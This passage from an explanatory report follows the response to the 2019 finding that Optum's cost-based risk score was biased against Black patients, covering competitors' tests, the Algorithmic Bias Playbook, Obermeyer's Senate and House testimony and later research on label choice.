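Wyden's proposed remedy, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, predated the study. He and Booker had introduced it earlier in 2019 to make companies identify and fix algorithms that produce biased or discriminatory decisions, and the study later gave the bill's sponsors a strong example. Wyden said in 2024 that the bill would require health-care systems to assess regularly whether the AI tools they develop or select are perpetuating harmful bias, and whether they are "being used as intended".

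That second check would have been awkward for both the hospital and Optum, because the hospital would have had to ask what the cost model was for and Optum would have needed an answer consistent with its marketing. More than four years after introducing the bill, Wyden was still asking Congress to pass it.

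## How did other companies respond, and are cost-based scores still in use?

Optum's competitors also sold scores that predicted cost, so the finding mattered beyond Optum. At least two responded publicly. Arcadia told its customers that its score relied on more than cost, and Milliman tested two of its Medicare models and reported finding no racial bias. Some insurers worked with Obermeyer's team on their algorithms. But Obermeyer told the Senate in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. There seems to be no public count of them, either from then or since.

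### Why the problem was not Optum's alone

The best evidence on the wider industry dates from three years before the study. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, paid for a comparison of the leading risk-scoring tools. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) compared 42 models from ten sources. The models included Impact Pro and others from Milliman, 3M, Johns Hopkins University, the University of California at San Diego and CMS.

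Hileman and Steele drew a sample of one million people from a database of commercial insurance claims. They fed records from 2012 into the 23 models that forecast the following year's costs, including Impact Pro's, and compared the scores with what each person's care cost in 2013. They measured how much of the variation in cost each model explained, how large its average error was, and how well it picked out the most expensive 1% of patients.

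They also checked for bias, in a sense. For each subgroup of patients they calculated a predictive ratio:

predictive ratio = average risk score ÷ average actual cost

Both averages are scaled so that the average for the whole population is 1. A ratio of 100% means the model was, on average, "perfectly unbiased for that group". Hileman and Steele calculated the ratios by medical condition, age and sex, level of spending, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race.

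Adding race would have made little difference. If Black patients cost 10% less than average because they get less care, and a model scores them 10% below average, the ratio of predicted to actual cost is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 100%, however sick they are.

Sellers used the results as advertising. Milliman (2016) announced that its software "topped the competition", and SCIO Health Analytics (2016) issued a press release about its performance. A company that had switched to predicting health would probably have ranked lower, since a health-based model is somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

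Some of the models are used for payment. The CMS model helps move money between insurers so that those with sicker customers do not lose out, and San Diego's helps states set Medicaid payments. Predicting cost is more natural for these purposes than for deciding which patients a hospital nurse should call.

### Silence, and a letter to customers

Eight of the largest health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the study when Scientific American contacted them. But Obermeyer told WIRED that he had privately received an "enormous response" from health systems, insurers and state commissions, and he offered to help them for free.

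Arcadia, which sells data software to health-care organisations, responded to the news coverage with an undated letter to its customers, *Arcadia statement on predictive analytics and bias*. In it, Gleeson, the company's chief strategy and innovation officer, explained that Arcadia's Impact Score combined three models. One predicted total medical expense, as Optum's did, and the others predicted avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. Gleeson also promised a further model focused on significant health events.

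The design is probably better than a pure cost score. In the 2019 experiment, predicting avoidable cost instead of total cost raised the Black share of the top group, and predicting chronic conditions raised it further. Gleeson wrote that the researchers had tested and recommended both of Arcadia's other approaches, but they had tested only one model, which predicted the two kinds of cost together, and had said that avoidable cost could be a useful label.

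Gleeson also reassured customers that past cost was only an optional, coarse input to the score. Leaving it out would not necessarily remove the bias found in the study, which came from the label, meaning what the model was trained to predict. A model without past spending as an input can still predict low future spending for people who get less care. Gleeson did not say how much weight the expense model had in the score or give any results by race.

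### Milliman's test of its own models

Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, did publish results by race. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two models that the firm sells for use with Medicare patients. Both use a year of diagnoses and other claims data to predict the cost of the next year's medical care and drugs. One uses a form of regression and the other machine learning.

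Rode and Leida used data that CMS releases to researchers on a 5% sample of people in traditional Medicare. They scored each person on 2016 claims, then counted the person's chronic conditions in 2017. After exclusions, they had 1,246,197 White people and 135,247 Black people. The Black group was younger, with an average age of 66 compared with 72, and most people on Medicare before 65 qualify through disability. To make the groups comparable, they drew a random sample of 135,247 White people with a similar spread of ages.

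The table shows the average number of chronic conditions in that matched sample.

| Group, by risk score | Machine learning: White | Machine learning: Black | Regression: White | Regression: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Top 5% | 20.7 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Top 3% | 21.7 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Top 1% | 23.7 | 23.5 | 24.6 | 24.7 |

Rode and Leida repeated the exercise with two more random samples of White people. Across all three samples and both models, Black people in the top groups had between 2.0% fewer and 1.9% more conditions than White people. They also resampled the first group 10,000 times, and the difference in the top 3% never exceeded 5%. They concluded there was no evidence of bias against either group.

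### Could Milliman's test have found the bias?

Milliman's sample was easily large enough to have revealed a gap like the 26% difference in *Science*. On this measure, the two models did not have the problem Optum's had.

The reason is less clear. Rode and Leida suggested that it was the models' design. The models do not use past cost as an input, make little use of procedure codes, and take into account whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis in an emergency department or an office. Rode and Leida could have tested this hypothesis by running a model that uses past costs on the same people, but they did not.

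Milliman's figures point to another explanation. In the matched sample, monthly spending in 2017 was $978 per Black person and $915 per White person, and the two groups had almost the same number of conditions. At the hospital in the *Science* study, Black patients cost less than White patients with the same number of conditions. If Black people in Milliman's data did not cost less than equally sick White people, a cost model would have had no gap to reproduce, however its makers designed it.

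Or perhaps they were sicker in ways that a count of conditions misses. Mild and severe diabetes both count as one condition, but severe diabetes costs more. If so, patients with equal scores and equal counts could still differ in need. Blood tests would help settle this, but Rode and Leida had only claims data. They also acknowledged that their analysis left out illnesses no doctor had recorded. A person who rarely sees a doctor will have a low score and a low count, and will look correctly ranked.

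The test covered only Medicare, whereas most of the patients in the *Science* study had commercial insurance. Milliman was also testing a product it sells, and it used that same product to count the chronic conditions. But the firm published full tables, including less tidy results, and used data that other researchers can obtain, so an outsider with access to the software could repeat the work.

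### What the researchers told other organisations to do

Obermeyer and Mullainathan turned their free advice into a manual. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, drew on work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They set out four steps for an organisation:

1. List every algorithm in use or in development, and put a senior person in charge of the list.
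2. Screen each one for bias.
3. Retrain the biased ones, or stop using them.
4. Set up regular audits, written records and a way for staff to report concerns.

The manual deals with cost scores in its second step. Staff write down the algorithm's ideal target, which is what it should predict given the decision it informs, and its actual target, which is the variable it does predict. The actual target can be hard to find out. In the manual's worked example, the head of a population health team describes a tool as a "risk engine" that predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's costs.

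Staff then test whether the score is calibrated for the ideal target as well as the actual one. Since no single variable captures health needs, Obermeyer and colleagues advise repeating the test with several, such as chronic conditions, blood pressure and blood sugar.

The team found the same kind of mismatch in other tools. Most American emergency departments decide whom to see first using an index based partly on how many resources a nurse expects each patient to use. At a large academic medical centre, the team asked emergency doctors and nurses which critical conditions they would least want to miss, and found that the index caught those conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

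Another partner wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. The usual method would treat untested patients as if their blood sugar were low. The partner instead trained a model only on people with test results, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to untested people whose predicted blood sugar was high. Early results suggested that patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods were overrepresented in this group.

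The manual names several partners, including Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina and Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, and reports that the team had replicated the original finding in other settings. But it does not match results to partners, and its only figures for a retrained care management score come from the 2019 experiment. It is therefore good evidence that insurers were looking at their algorithms, but not that any particular insurer replaced a cost score. UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* quotes Emily Bembeneck, one of the manual's authors, as saying that better regulation is among the best remedies.

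Staff at the insurer Independence Blue Cross joined researchers from MIT and Berkeley, including Obermeyer, to write a guide to bias in insurers' own models. *The Potential For Bias In Machine Learning And Opportunities For Health Insurers* (Gervasi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traced where bias can enter between the collection of data and a business decision. One problem it identified arises before anyone chooses the label a model will predict. Insurers less often build predictive models for rare diseases or for those that mainly affect minority groups, such as sickle cell anaemia, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Be wary of machine learning, study warns health insurers*.

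### Obermeyer's testimony in 2024 and 2025

In his written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) praised the senators' 2019 letters to insurers but said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He added that many tools that predict costs were still being sold as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs".

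Obermeyer named no products and gave no numbers, so nobody can check his statement from the testimony alone. He was in a better position than most to know, though, because he had advised companies, federal regulators and state attorneys general.

He proposed that public programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid use their buying power by paying for an AI tool only if it met three conditions. The developer would have to state exactly what the tool predicts, so that no one would mistake a cost model for a measure of need. An evaluation on completely independent data would have to show that the predictions were accurate overall and within protected groups. And the price would depend on the value to patients and the health system, such as years of life gained or later costs avoided.

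For cost scores, the first condition matters far more than the second, on which Optum's model would have done well. An honestly described cost model could meet both conditions, and a hospital could still buy it and use it to choose patients, but the hospital would know that the model predicted cost.

Obermeyer disclosed in a footnote that he co-founded Dandelion Health, which evaluates algorithms on its own national dataset. Two foundations funded the service so that it was free, but a rule requiring independent evaluation would presumably bring the company more work.

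He made a similar case at a December 2025 House hearing on health-care costs, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2026). In his opening statement, he urged the Food and Drug Administration to ask whether an AI tool predicts what it is supposed to, and urged CMS to create payment codes for tools that improve outcomes or reduce costs. He mentioned racial bias once, as a problem that open evaluation can catch, and did not discuss cost-based scores.

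### Newer evidence

Medicare still uses a cost-based score to pay the private insurers in Medicare Advantage, whose plans cover more than half of the people on Medicare. Its algorithms predict cost from age, sex and diagnoses, and it pays insurers more for patients whom it expects to be expensive (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two alternative algorithms that aim at fairer levels of spending instead of reproducing past ones. This dispute is about payments to insurers and offers little evidence about how hospitals choose patients for extra help.

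There is much less evidence on whether cost-based scores are still in use. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey in 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes such as detecting fraud and approving treatment. That figure does not show how many rank patients by predicted cost.

Researchers have meanwhile made the bias easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels from the 2019 experiment using the records of only 1,024 patients. People still have to think of alternative labels before the method can compare them.

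*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026) revisits the original score and compares two simple models that differ only in the label they were trained to predict. Predicting health instead of cost narrowed the gap by 0.47 chronic conditions, give or take about 0.12; the average patient had 1.35. The result confirms the 2019 explanation of the bias with a different kind of model, but the study did not test any product now on sale.

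Actuaries returned to the subject in December 2025, when the American Academy of Actuaries, a separate body from the Society, published the first of three planned papers on algorithmic bias. *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (Ruzicka, Gomez et al., 2025) uses the *Science* study as an example of harm, but describes the algorithm as "less accurate for Black patients". An actuary who took that literally would check only the cost forecasts, find that they were accurate, and approve the model.
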